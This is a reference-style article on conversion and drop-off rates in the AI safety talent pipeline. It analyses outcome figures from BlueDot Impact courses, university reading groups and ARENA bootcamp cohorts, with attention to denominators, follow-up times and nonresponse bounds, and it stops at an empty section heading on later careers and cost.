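# Conversion and drop-off rates in the AI safety talent pipeline

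## Stages, conversion rates and how they are measured

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people entered the field through short programs outside the ordinary university degree, such as reading courses, bootcamps and mentored research projects. People in the field call the route through these programs to a job the talent pipeline. Students deciding whether to apply, program directors and funders all want to know how many of every 100 people who start a course end up in paid safety work.

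The percentages that programs publish may cover different groups, such as everyone who received an offer or only the people who replied to a survey. Readers have to work out who is included in each percentage before comparing them.

### The usual stages

Most accounts of the pipeline begin with an introductory course of part-time reading and discussion for people with no research experience. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, for example, is free and online, and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. University reading groups serve a similar purpose. Technical training comes next and teaches the engineering skills that research needs. ARENA, for example, is an in-person bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks. Part-time research projects let people try research alongside a degree or job. SPAR pairs them remotely with a mentor for three months, typically at 5 to 20 hours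 a week. Research fellowships are usually full-time and paid. The best-known is MATS, where scholars carry out a project under an established researcher. The last stage is a paid role, such as at a research organisation like Redwood Research, on an AI company's safety team, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The boundaries between these stages are not clear-cut. SPAR describes itself as a research fellowship, though it is part-time and requires no prior research experience. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a post by a participant in a training program for generalists, groups SPAR with MATS. A "fellowship to job" rate therefore depends on whether it includes SPAR participants.

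People also skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, collects career histories of people now in the field. Adam Kaufman went from a reading group at Harvard to MATS and then to a job at Redwood. Neel Nanda did three research internships in a year and then accepted an offer from the AI company Anthropic. Catherine Brewer did two fellowships before becoming a grantmaker. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research on a grant during a PhD, paused the PhD for MATS, and founded the organisation Apollo Research. Max Nadeau entered the field by teaching at a Redwood bootcamp after three weeks of learning the material himself. The grantmaker admits to cherry-picking these stories to some extent, so they show that other routes exist but not how common they are.

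Some people take the stages out of order or try to skip some. A commenter under *A complete overview* took a BlueDot course only after being rejected for a job at Coefficient Giving. In a comment on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, one reader suggests taking an introductory course and then applying to competitive paid fellowships, "just to check you can't get in directly". That may be sensible advice, but it lowers the fellowships' acceptance rates by adding applicants who are unlikely to get in.

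Counting the same person in several programs also distorts the figures. If one person takes BlueDot's course, then SPAR, then MATS, and then finds a job, all three programs can truthfully list that job among their outcomes.

### One cohort, many rates

A conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach a named later stage within a stated time. Drop-off is the share who do not. It includes people who were rejected, withdrew or chose other work, and people the organisers lost track of. *A complete overview* describes two kinds of drop-off: applicants who stop applying after a rejection, and "fellowship hopping", in which people move from one fellowship to the next, mostly while applying for jobs that are hard to get. Fellowship hoppers are still in the field, but a count of jobs does not distinguish them from people who have left.

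An invented cohort makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose 100 people apply to a course. The organisers admit 50, all 50 start, and 40 finish. A year later the organisers send those 40 a survey, and 20 reply. Twelve of the 40 finishers are now doing safety work of some kind, 8 of whom replied and 4 of whom did not. Assume for simplicity that none of the other 60 applicants found such work. (In reality some would, and the organisers would rarely hear about it.) The denominator, meaning the group that the rate is a share of, then does the following:

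| Denominator | People in it | Of these, in safety work | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| People admitted | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Finishers | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Survey respondents | 20 | 8 | 40% |

All four rates are correct, but 24% is the right one for a question about people who start a course. Organisers who publish 40% leave out the ten people who quit and the twenty who never answered.

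Follow-up time, the gap between the program and the count, matters as much. Three months after the course, perhaps only 4 of the 40 finishers (10%) are in safety work, because hiring rounds are slow, compared with 30% after a year. After three years, 20 may have done safety work at some point and 14 may still do it, so the organisers could report 50% or 35%. A program that pools its old and new cohorts mixes several follow-up times in one rate. US colleges have a convention for follow-up time, coordinated by the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE). The survey in NACE's *Graduate Outcomes* covers the first six months after graduation. A graduate who reports a job early in the collection period but has lost it by the end is counted as still seeking.

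The definition of the outcome can change the reported conversion rate the most. Of the 12 people in safety work at one year, say 6 are employees, 2 are independent researchers, who work without an employer on grants or savings, and 4 are writing a PhD on a safety-related subject. Counting only employees gives a rate of 15% of finishers. Adding the independent researchers gives 20%, and adding the PhD students gives 30%. If the organisers count any "impactful role", which can include pandemic prevention or general technology policy, 6 more finishers might qualify, and the rate would be 45%.

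Different combinations of these choices give very different rates. Employees make up 6% of applicants. If 3 of the 6 additional people answered the survey, people in impactful roles make up 55% of respondents. Among people who start, 16% have paid work, provided that both independent researchers live on grants and a grant counts as pay.

Colleges avoid part of this difficulty by defining success broadly. According to NACE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the "career outcome rate" includes part-time work, freelancing, military service and further study, and colleges do not judge whether a job relates to the graduate's degree, since that is open to interpretation. An AI safety program has to make that judgment, because it wants to count the participants whose jobs relate to AI safety.

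Finally, some participants already work in AI safety before the course begins. BlueDot read the application and CV of each participant in its 2022 course to estimate how many already worked in the field when they were accepted, and BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that number alongside the number who worked in it later. Without such a baseline, a course can raise its conversion rate by admitting more people who already work in AI safety.

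### Worst-case bounds

In the invented cohort the reader can see that the respondents did better than the people who stayed silent. Real organisers cannot. They know two things: the response rate *r*, which is the share of alumni who answered, and the share *s* of those respondents who have the outcome. They do not know *q*, the share of non-respondents who have it. The true rate *p* is the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

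*p* = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*q*

Since *q* is a share, it lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 assumes that no non-respondent has the outcome, and setting it to 1 assumes that every one of them does. The true rate must therefore satisfy

*rs* ≤ *p* ≤ *rs* + (1 − *r*)

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) derives this interval for election polls, where pollsters don't know how the people who hang up would vote. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the same argument for missing outcomes of any kind.

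For the cohort, *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4. The lower bound is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and the upper bound adds the 50% who did not respond, giving 70%. The true rate, 30%, is between the two. Suppose a second program heard from 90% of its alumni and found 30% of those respondents in safety work. Its bounds would be 27% and 37%. The first program's headline figure is ten points higher (40% against 30%), but the survey data cannot rule out that a smaller share of its alumni work in safety.

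The width of the interval is 1 − *r*, the share who did not respond, so a cohort of 4,000 with the same response rate would leave the same 50-point gap. The usual margin of error does not account for this gap because it measures only random sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, which reported a margin of ±2.8 percentage points although only about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach had taken part. At that response rate, the worst-case bounds cover almost everything from 0 to 100%.

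Reporting the respondents' rate as the rate for all alumni assumes that *q* equals *s*. This treats outcomes as "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it is. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and there is little reason to think alumni surveys are an exception. Alumni with a new job at a well-known laboratory have good news to share, so they may be more likely to respond than those who went back to their old careers.

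The statistician William Cochran helped propose a related worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 but, as Manski recounts, later judged the values it produced too large to be useful. Manski answers that a wide interval honestly reflects what the data can support, and that anyone who wants a narrower one can add assumptions openly for others to judge. For a placement survey, the natural assumption is that non-respondents did no better than respondents. This caps *q* at *s* and narrows the cohort's interval from 20–70% to 20–40%. The assumption seems reasonable but not certain, since people who have just started a demanding job also ignore surveys.

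If a pollster knows nothing about the non-respondents but must report a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the interval, because it minimizes the largest possible error. In the cohort the midpoint is 45%, which is higher than the rate among respondents. Few program directors would believe that figure, which suggests that they do know something about who fails to reply. They would do better to state that knowledge as a bound on *q*.

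### Surveys, profile searches and admissions records

Published figures come from three kinds of source, including surveys. Surveys can collect information that outsiders can't see, such as whether a person at an AI company works on safety or on capabilities (mainly making the systems more powerful). Some people don't respond and others answer inaccurately, and the bounds can reflect only the first problem. Results also depend on who sends the survey and who receives it. Coefficient Giving asked people in or near the field in 2020 and 2023 what had shaped their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that the funder found respondents in an ad hoc way, in part through organisations that recruit and train people, and that people answering a funder may have had that funder's grantees in mind. This sort of survey is also poorly suited to measuring conversion, because it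 mainly reaches people who entered the field or seemed likely to, and hardly anyone who dropped out.

Researchers can search public profiles without alumni's cooperation. They look up each name on LinkedIn, personal websites and publication pages, and record what the person appears to be doing. This misses people who have no profile or an outdated one. Job titles are often vague: Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, is a "member of technical staff", which could also describe someone working on capabilities. If researchers count everyone they cannot find as not working in the field, they get *rs*, the lower bound, whereas a survey report normally gives *s*. With *r* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.4, two programs whose alumni had done equally well would report 20% if measured by search and 40% if measured by survey. NACE advises colleges to confirm what they find on LinkedIn with the graduate.

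Admissions records are the most complete of the three for the early stages, since every applicant submits a form. But each organisation records only what happens in its own program, so its files still list an applicant as rejected after they complete another organisation's program. The files also omit people who never apply, such as those who study ARENA's published teaching materials on their own, for whom ARENA runs a Slack group. Records can be incomplete even for participants. In 2022 BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended its sessions, because facilitators mostly ignored the form for reporting attendance, so its published rate is a share of the people offered a place.

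Organisers can learn more participants' outcomes by combining sources. For the 2022 course, BlueDot Impact used application forms to establish where participants started, then looked up alumni online and sent them a survey in January 2024. Colleges also combine sources, and NACE asks them to publish a "knowledge rate", the share of graduates whose outcome the college knows from any source, alongside the outcome rate. The knowledge rate can replace *r* in the formula, but at NACE's target of 65% the bounds are still 35 percentage points apart.

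NACE also rejects the older term "placement rate" because colleges do not place graduates in jobs. The same caution applies to reading a conversion rate as a program's effect, because participants might have reached the same outcome without the program, and nobody can observe what they would have done. If 9 of the 12 people in the invented cohort would have entered the field anyway, the course's counterfactual effect is 3 people. Estimating how many would have entered anyway requires separate methods.

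## Introductory courses and reading groups: BlueDot Impact

The best evidence on how many people go from an introductory course into AI safety work comes from a single cohort, accepted onto BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course in 2022. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) BlueDot has since taught thousands more people, and it estimated in 2024 that over 100 local groups were running courses from its reading lists. Only a few organisers of these later courses have reported what participants did afterwards. For most of the courses, the published figures cover only attendance.

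### The 2022 cohort

The course was the second round of *AI Safety Fundamentals: Alignment*, with a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications, made 342 offers and spent roughly £440 per student. Staff judged from the application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety when they were accepted.

About two years later, the staff concluded from their online searches and the January 2024 alumni survey that 123 people were doing "AI safety-motivated work" roughly full-time. BlueDot reports this as 37% of the cohort, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. The small difference may be a rounding error, or BlueDot may have left out a few people and used a denominator of about 332.

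The count of 123 could be too low or too high, even with two sources. It leaves out anyone working in the field who had no public profile and did not answer the survey. It may also be inflated, because BlueDot's own staff decided what counted as safety-motivated work and had an interest in a high number. BlueDot did not publish the survey's response rate or say whether the 123 included PhD students and independent researchers.

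The 36% is a share of offers because BlueDot has no reliable attendance records from which to count finishers. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, estimated that 44% of participants in BlueDot's next alignment course, in early 2023, attended the last session of the reading and discussion phase. Using that figure as a rough guide to the 2022 course, about 150 of the 342 finished. If all 123 people who went on to work in AI safety were finishers, then 82% of finishers did so. It seems more plausible that a fair number of the 123 stopped attending early, which would mean that BlueDot's total includes people who saw rather little of the course.

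The 123 make up 27% of applicants, assuming that none of the 108 people without an offer entered the field. That assumption is probably false. Jones (2024) reports in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that when BlueDot staff spot-checked a few of the applicants they had rejected for a 2024 course, they found people who had since got into AI safety or were seriously trying to.

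### Who had planned to enter the field

Subtracting the 18 who were already in the field from the 123 leaves 105 newcomers, or more if any of the 18 were no longer there two years later. BlueDot Impact grouped the 105 by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five had said that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, because they either planned to do something else or had not done any career planning.

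BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety if they had not taken the course, though the conclusion of its post credits the course with all 20. It claims that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better work in them. The evidence is what alumni wrote in the survey, and BlueDot did not estimate how many months the course had saved anyone.

The split is useful because people stated their plans before the course, so the course cannot have influenced their answers. But plans are a crude guide to what someone would have done without it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the follow-up period, and some people with no interest in AI safety that January would surely have taken it up by 2024 without a reading group. Some of the 85 had only vague plans and might have given up on them without the course. The course's real effect could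 therefore be smaller or larger than 20 people, and measuring it requires a comparison group, which a later section discusses.

Of the 324 people who were not yet in the field, 219 did not enter it. BlueDot also did not report how many of those 219 had wanted a career in AI safety, so prospective students cannot tell how often people with that goal entered the field. If 200 of the 324 had said they wanted such a career, the entry rate would be 43% for them (85 of 200) and 16% for the others (20 of 124). If only 100 had said so, the rates would be 85% and 9%.

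The cost per person depends heavily on whom one counts. At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000.

| People counted | Number | Conversion rate | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in safety work in 2024 | 123 | 36% of 342 offers | about £1,220 |
| Newcomers to the field | 105 | 32% of the 324 not already in it | about £1,430 |
| Newcomers BlueDot credits to the course | 20 | 6% of the same 324 | about £7,520 |

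The last figure is six times the first. All three assume that "per student" means per offer. If only 250 people started and the £440 refers to them, the total falls to £110,000 and the cost per credited newcomer to £5,500. The last row also puts no value on helping the 85, which understates the course's benefit if it did bring their careers forward. None of the rows includes the cost of any bootcamps and fellowships people attended between the course and the job. For a funder, £7,520 is still cheap for one additional full-time safety worker, if the 20 really are additional.

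### The claim that 25% land "impactful roles"

As of November 2026, BlueDot Impact's homepage gives a different figure, stating that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* preserves a copy of the homepage from 20 March 2026 with the same sentence and a count of more than 6,000 alumni. By November the count had risen to more than 10,000, but the percentage had not changed. The newer graduates may have done exactly as well as the older ones, but it seems likelier that nobody had recalculated the figure.

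BlueDot has not published the basis for its 25% figure. It does not define an impactful role, and since it also teaches biosecurity, jobs in pandemic prevention presumably count. It also does not state which cohorts it counted, how it learned their outcomes or how many people responded. Such omissions are common among AI safety programs. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of 17 of them, only two publish a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. The review singles out BlueDot's 25% in arguing that better-funded programs tend to be less rigorous.

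The 25% rate and the 36% rate from 2022 are measured too differently to show whether conversion has fallen. The older rate is a share of offers, counts only safety work, allows about two years and includes the 5% who were already in the field. The newer rate is a share of graduates, counts a wider set of jobs and allows six months. Counting only graduates makes a large difference by itself. On BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, 74% of participants attended the last discussion session and 36% submitted a final project. If graduating means attending the last session, 25% of graduates is about 18% of participants, and if it means submitting a project, it is 9%. Both figures assume that people who dropped out found no such role.

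BlueDot also offers "career transition grants" of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field. If it counts people living on these grants as having landed an impactful role, then it has paid for part of its own placement rate. The grants may be a good use of money, but receiving one is different from being hired by an employer.

BlueDot's other public totals are hard to reconcile with 25%. In a 2025 job advert, BlueDot wrote that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 of them worked in high-impact jobs, which is 20%. On a course page from November 2026, it describes more than 10,000 people trained, with "100s" now working on making AI go well. Taken literally, that is less than 10%. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, or 1,250 if the 25% covers only graduates and half of those trained graduated. Perhaps "high-impact jobs" is a much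 broader category than "making AI go well", or perhaps the course page is loosely worded. The 25% isn't usable as a conversion rate without a definition of which jobs count and a denominator.

### Growth since 2022

The 342 people in the 2022 cohort are about 3% of the people BlueDot has now taught. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. Monthly courses began in 2025, and the total passed 10,000 in 2026. These figures are best treated as approximate. The 400 participants outnumber the 342 offers, so they may include people from another course. In a 2024 profile, BlueDot Impact claimed over 2,000 graduates since 2022, but its figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300. Graduates from early 2024 may explain part of the gap.

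A cohort from BlueDot's early, small period may not resemble later ones, mainly because of who applied. Until the start of 2023 BlueDot relied entirely on word of mouth, so people heard of the course from someone who already cared about AI safety. At least 103 of the 342 people in the 2022 cohort (the 18 and the 85) were in the field or hoping to join it. By 2024 BlueDot was buying advertisements, though recommendations still brought in 60% of accepted participants for the March 2024 course. The largest specific sources were the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good per unit of effort, and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Jones reports that BlueDot accepted only 14% of the people who came through LinkedIn advertisements, and that 33% of those it accepted dropped out, against 17% on average. The numbers were small, and BlueDot thought its advertising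 had been poor. For the June 2024 course, it spent about £228 on LinkedIn advertising per accepted applicant from LinkedIn, roughly half of what it had cost to teach a student in 2022.

The courses have also changed. In early 2024 they took about five hours a week for two to three months. They now take 25 to 40 hours in total, and a participant can finish one in a week. BlueDot added governance and biosecurity courses in 2023, so its alumni now include many people who never studied alignment. Most people now begin with a general course called *AGI Strategy* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) and specialise afterwards. Because one person may complete several courses, a rate per course completed could differ from a rate per person.

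BlueDot expects its recent courses to do more good than the 2022 one. It says the teaching is better, paid facilitators have replaced last-minute recruits, and graduates have far more openings. In 2022 the curriculum was a static list of readings, and the discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts. BlueDot now also looks for promising participants during the course and introduces them to hiring managers. These changes could raise the conversion rate, but 85 of the 105 newcomers in 2022 had wanted to enter the field before the first session. If prior motivation explains much of the 2022 conversion rate, a larger and less committed intake would probably convert at a lower rate even with better teaching, and more graduates would compete for each opening.

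### Attendance and completion at BlueDot

BlueDot built its own attendance tracking during 2023, and its figures for 2024 are much more reliable. In March 2024, 74% of participants on the alignment course attended the last session of the learning phase. Participants were then supposed to spend four weeks on their own project. Only 54% came to the first project session and 39% to the last, and 36% submitted something. Jones blames part of the sudden fall on BlueDot reshuffling the groups between the two phases, which separated people who had got to know each other.

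In the June 2024 round, BlueDot kept the groups together and gave participants templates for proposing and writing up a project. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that the share who submitted a project rose to 50%, and the share who submitted one that the judges rated high-quality rose from 15% to 28%. Attendance late in the learning phase fell to 67%, from a March figure given as 71% in this retrospective and 74% in the earlier one, possibly because the course had become a week longer. Completion therefore rose between March and June if measured by projects but fell if measured by attendance. Jones does not give the number of participants, so it is impossible to know how much of either change was due to chance.

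BlueDot compares itself with massive online courses, where typically 2 to 15% of people finish an eight-week course. This comparison favours BlueDot because anyone can enrol in those courses with a click, while BlueDot selects people from written applications and expects them to attend a small group every week. University tutorials, with attendance of roughly 30 to 60%, are a fairer comparison, and BlueDot's courses compare well with these too. BlueDot does not appear to have published equivalent figures for its courses in 2025 and 2026, when it taught most of its students.

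Attendance varies with career stage. In March 2024, professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high school students 4.5. These averages include people who attended no sessions. Jones suggests that professionals have steadier schedules and that those who sign up for an online course may be more serious about it than the typical undergraduate.

A person who drops out of a course has not necessarily left the pipeline. BlueDot scores each application, and Jones checked whether the scores predicted what people did on the course. Applicants with the top score were about as likely as everyone else to miss at most one session (28% against 30%) and to submit a high-quality project (14% against 12%), but facilitators singled them out as promising more often (11% against 5%). From interviews, Jones concluded that the strongest applicants were keener but also busier, and that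 some with senior roles skipped the project because their job already involved similar work. Jones calls impact on the field slow and very difficult to measure. BlueDot has not published a comparison of later careers between people who finished and people who did not, so the completion rate does not show how participants' careers turned out.

### Student groups and local courses

Many universities have a student AI safety group, and most groups run a reading course of six to eight weeks, often called an "introductory fellowship". The course involves no research, so this reference does not count it as a research fellowship. The organisers are usually volunteers, and their figures are rougher than BlueDot's.

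AIS Collab Germany, which runs discussion groups for students and professionals, has published some of the most complete counts. In winter 2023 it had 118 applicants, of whom 55 never came and 63 came at least once. Thirty completed the course, or 25% of applicants and 48% of those who showed up. The largest loss came before the first session, and a completion rate based only on people who showed up leaves it out. In summer 2024 it accepted 82 of 83 applicants. Sixty came at least once and 38 completed the course, or 46% of those accepted and 63% of those who showed up. In 2025 it accepted 312 of 372 applicants, but the organisers had not yet filled in how many completed the course. The share of accepted people who became active is not comparable between the last two rounds, because "active" meant attending a session in 2024 and being assigned to a group in 2025. The organisers reported 73%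 for 2024 and 76% for 2025, and described the change as a slight improvement.

The German organisers also report that about a quarter of participants planned to pursue a career in AI safety. About 18 of the 63 active participants answered the winter survey and about 8 of 60 answered the summer one, so a quarter of the summer respondents is about two people. Depending on how the non-respondents would have answered, the share of all active participants with such plans could be anywhere from 7 to 79% in winter and from 3 to 90% in summer. The organisers call the results "indicative rather than definitive", which may overstate how much they show.

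ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer program that paid its students a stipend, got survey responses from all its graduates. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, the survey was anonymous, but students had to confirm that they had completed it before they were paid. It covered only what graduates thought on the last day. The organisers left the question of what graduates went on to do for a later survey, when they presumably could no longer make the stipend conditional on a response.

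The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative received 359 applications for its introductory courses in the 2025–26 academic year and accepted about 169 people, 126 for technical groups and 43 for policy groups. By the end, the technical groups were at about 50% of their starting size and the policy groups at about 85%, though the organisers describe both percentages as rough. If everyone accepted also started, about 100 of the 169 remained.

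| Course | People | Reached the end | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment, early 2023 | unpublished | 44% (estimate) | 17% |
| BlueDot pandemics, October 2023 | about 100 | 62% | 25% |
| BlueDot alignment, March 2024 | unpublished | 74% or 71% | 36% |
| BlueDot alignment, June 2024 | unpublished | 67% | 50% |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 118 applicants | 25% | fewer than 5 projects |
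| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 82 accepted | 46% | 2 projects |
| Georgia Tech technical, 2025–26 | about 126 accepted | about 50% | not reported |
| Georgia Tech policy, 2025–26 | about 43 accepted | about 85% | not reported |

Somewhere between a quarter and 85% of people reach the end of an introductory course, and in most of these courses 44 to 74% do. These figures are not strictly comparable because "reached the end" means attendance at or near the last discussion session for BlueDot, "successful completion" for the German course, and the size of the remaining groups for Georgia Tech.

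Few of those who finish stay involved with the group that taught them. In the previous academic year, the Georgia Tech group had run 16 groups of six to eight students, or roughly 100 to 130 people. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, which is at most about 25 people. They also estimate that over 90% of their engaged members had taken the course, but this figure doesn't show how likely a new participant is to become one. Recruitment material that gives only the second kind of figure can make a course look like a near-certain route into the field.

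The group's technical self-study program, which followed the introductory course and used ARENA's materials, lost even more people. Of about 40 participants, 2 were still working with the group when the organisers closed it.

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reports that more than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time roles in 2025–26. Dividing 15 by that year's 169 participants gives 9%, but the two groups are different. One of those who moved on, Parv, was already helping to run the initiative the year before and is now chief of staff at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A fellowship is also just another step in the pipeline, and some fellows will drop out after it. The organisers add that almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed an early interest in AI safety.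 That fits the 2022 BlueDot cohort, in which four out of five newcomers had planned to enter the field.

*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers 61 participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals, as BlueDot's course was formerly known. The vast majority said their next step would be to look for a job, internship or fellowship. These answers are weak evidence of how many found one. They also don't show that the course changed participants' plans, since people who already wanted such a job are the most likely to sign up.

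A group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver measured career intentions at the start and end of its first introductory course, for which it received 58 applications and accepted 32 people. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, reports that participants anonymously rated how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rating was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered after the first session and 3.69 among the 16 who answered after the last. The median was 3.5 both times. The small rise in the average may only reflect less interested people leaving. If the 16 were all among the original 22 and none of them changed their mind, the average would still have risen to 3.69 as long as the other six had averaged about 2.7 at the start.

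Josh had hoped that strong arguments about the risks would be enough to turn many students towards the field, but he took these results as evidence that they are not. The group twice tried to get participants to do short projects. Nobody completed one the first time, and two people came the second time. Even so, the founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, out of roughly 50 who took part in the group's programs in its first year. The true figure could be higher than this 14% or so, since the founders did not follow up with everyone. They guess that the group played a part in some of those seven careers. They also suspect that UBC students are at a disadvantage, because the university has few staff interested in AI safety and the city has no significant AI safety organisation.

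## Technical training courses: ARENA and TARA

After an introductory course, people who want to do technical safety research can learn to build and test AI models at ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a full-time, five-week bootcamp in London. Participants code in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The next three cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). Participants spend the last week on a project. ARENA pays for travel and accommodation but doesn't provide a stipend.

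ARENA publishes a report on each cohort. Its admissions figures are more complete than most, but its career figures stop on the last day of the course. TARA, a part-time Australian course that uses ARENA's teaching materials, had only 21 participants in its first year but has followed up with them twice since.

### From 571 applications to 26 finishers

ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth cohort, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It chose participants using a written application, a coding test and interviews. In one place it reports making 30 offers, and in another it reports selecting 35 people, 8 of whom could not attend for personal reasons. The figure of 35 fits better because 27 people started. ARENA does not explain the difference, but it aims for 30 participants in each cohort, so it may have made 30 offers at first and then replaced some of the people who declined.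 Of the 27 who started, 26 finished.

If 35 is right, ARENA selected 6% of applicants, 77% of those selected started, and 96% of those who started finished. If 30 is right, the acceptance rate is nearly the same, but the drop-off between offer and first day is 10% instead of 23%.

ARENA's 96% completion rate is very high compared with the 44 to 74% of most introductory courses. This must be partly because its participants have passed a coding test, set aside five weeks and, in many cases, travelled to another country. People who would have dropped out of a less demanding course probably never start this one. ARENA does not report what happened to the 8 people who could not come or the 536 applicants it did not select, some of whom presumably entered the field by another route.

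### Jobs secured before the course began

On the last day, ARENA asked the 26 finishers about their career plans:

| Status at the end of the course | People | Share of finishers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed full-time safety job, starting within four months | 6 | 23% |
| In one or more hiring processes | 6 | 23% |
| Applying for safety roles | 8 | 31% |
| Planning to apply | 5 | 19% |
| Not planning to apply | 1 | 4% |

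Six of the 26 finishers (23%) had safety jobs by the end of the course, but ARENA states that all six had their offers before it began. They would presumably have started the same jobs even if ARENA had cancelled the course a week beforehand. None of the other 20, who arrived without offers, had a confirmed job when they left.

That zero is as poor a measure of the course as the 23%, because many employers take longer than five weeks to hire anyone. Two of the six people in hiring processes told ARENA that this was a direct result of being on the course or in its building, which ARENA shares with several safety organisations. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had a job yet. If both are hired, and neither would have found similar work otherwise, the course will have added two people to the field, or 8% of those who finished it. Some of the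 13 people who were applying or planning to apply may add to that number later.

Most fifth-cohort participants with confirmed jobs already had them on the first day of the course. According to ARENA, they came largely because the material would help them do those jobs better. The course may well have made them better researchers, but job counts don't measure that benefit. The evidence for it is participants' ratings of their own skills. In the eighth cohort, the average self-rating rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 for evaluations and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning.

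ARENA also picks people who were likely to enter the field anyway. One of its two main selection criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. Eight of the 26 came from safety work or fellowships, a group in which ARENA includes independent researchers and people who had just finished another program. Even a job found a year after the course would partly reflect this selection.

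The one person not planning to apply for safety roles wanted to work at the intersection of AI safety and biosecurity. ARENA counts that person as having left the pipeline, but a count of "impactful roles" like BlueDot's would probably include them.

### The earlier cohorts

ARENA's reports on its previous four cohorts give much the same measures:

| Cohort | Applications | Selected | Started | Finished | Confirmed safety jobs at the end | Applying or planning to |
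|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 33 | 33 (inferred) | 4 (12%) | 24 |
| 5.0, Apr–May 2025 | about 350 | 33 | 28 | 28 (inferred) | 8 (29%) | 19 |
| 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | about 280 | 31 | 27 | 27 (inferred) | 4 (15%) | 23 |
| 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | about 370 | 34, plus 4 from earlier rounds | 29 | 29 (inferred) | none reported | 24 or 25 |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 (or 30) | 27 | 26 | 6 (23%) | 13, plus 6 in hiring processes |

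Only the report on the eighth cohort states how many people finished. For the other cohorts, the number who started matches the number of participants ARENA describes at the end, so apparently nobody dropped out. The application counts are approximate; for the fifth cohort, ARENA first gave about 350 and later about 330.

The share of ARENA participants with confirmed jobs fell from 29% in the fifth cohort to 15% in the sixth and zero in the seventh, yet the course barely changed. ARENA describes the sixth round as structurally "essentially identical" to the fifth and uses the same words to compare the seventh with the sixth. A change in participants explains the fall better than a change in teaching. The two cohorts with the most confirmed jobs were the fifth, which included eight alignment researchers, and the eighth, which included eight people from safety work or fellowships. The sixth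 had one alignment researcher and the seventh had three safety researchers. The match is rough, since the categories differ between reports and each cohort is small, but it suggests that the job figure mainly reflects who attended.

Higher enjoyment does not correspond to a higher job figure either. The seventh cohort gave the course its highest rating, 9.7 out of 10, and ARENA considered the round arguably the most successful of its 2025 grant period. Four of the 29 participants were in hiring processes, one of which resulted from the course.

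The definition of a job is also loose in places. For the fifth cohort, ARENA counted people with offers "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" full-time technical safety work, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students. Someone returning to a PhD could therefore count as having a confirmed job. ARENA used the same wording for the sixth cohort.

Across all five cohorts, 22 of 143 finishers (15%) had confirmed full-time jobs on the last day. All six people with jobs in the eighth cohort and most of the eight in the fifth had their offers before they arrived, which makes at least 11 of the 22. At most 11 people (8% of finishers) therefore got a full-time job during the course, and the number could be much lower, because ARENA does not report when the other cohorts' offers came. One person in the sixth cohort also found a part-time safety role through ARENA.

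Someone who drops out of one ARENA cohort may join the next. Three people selected for the sixth cohort deferred to the seventh, probably among the four ARENA carried over from earlier rounds. Another person selected for the sixth took a job instead. ARENA does not state whether the job was in AI safety. If it was, that person entered the field but appears in the figures only as someone who never started the course.

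### Later careers and cost

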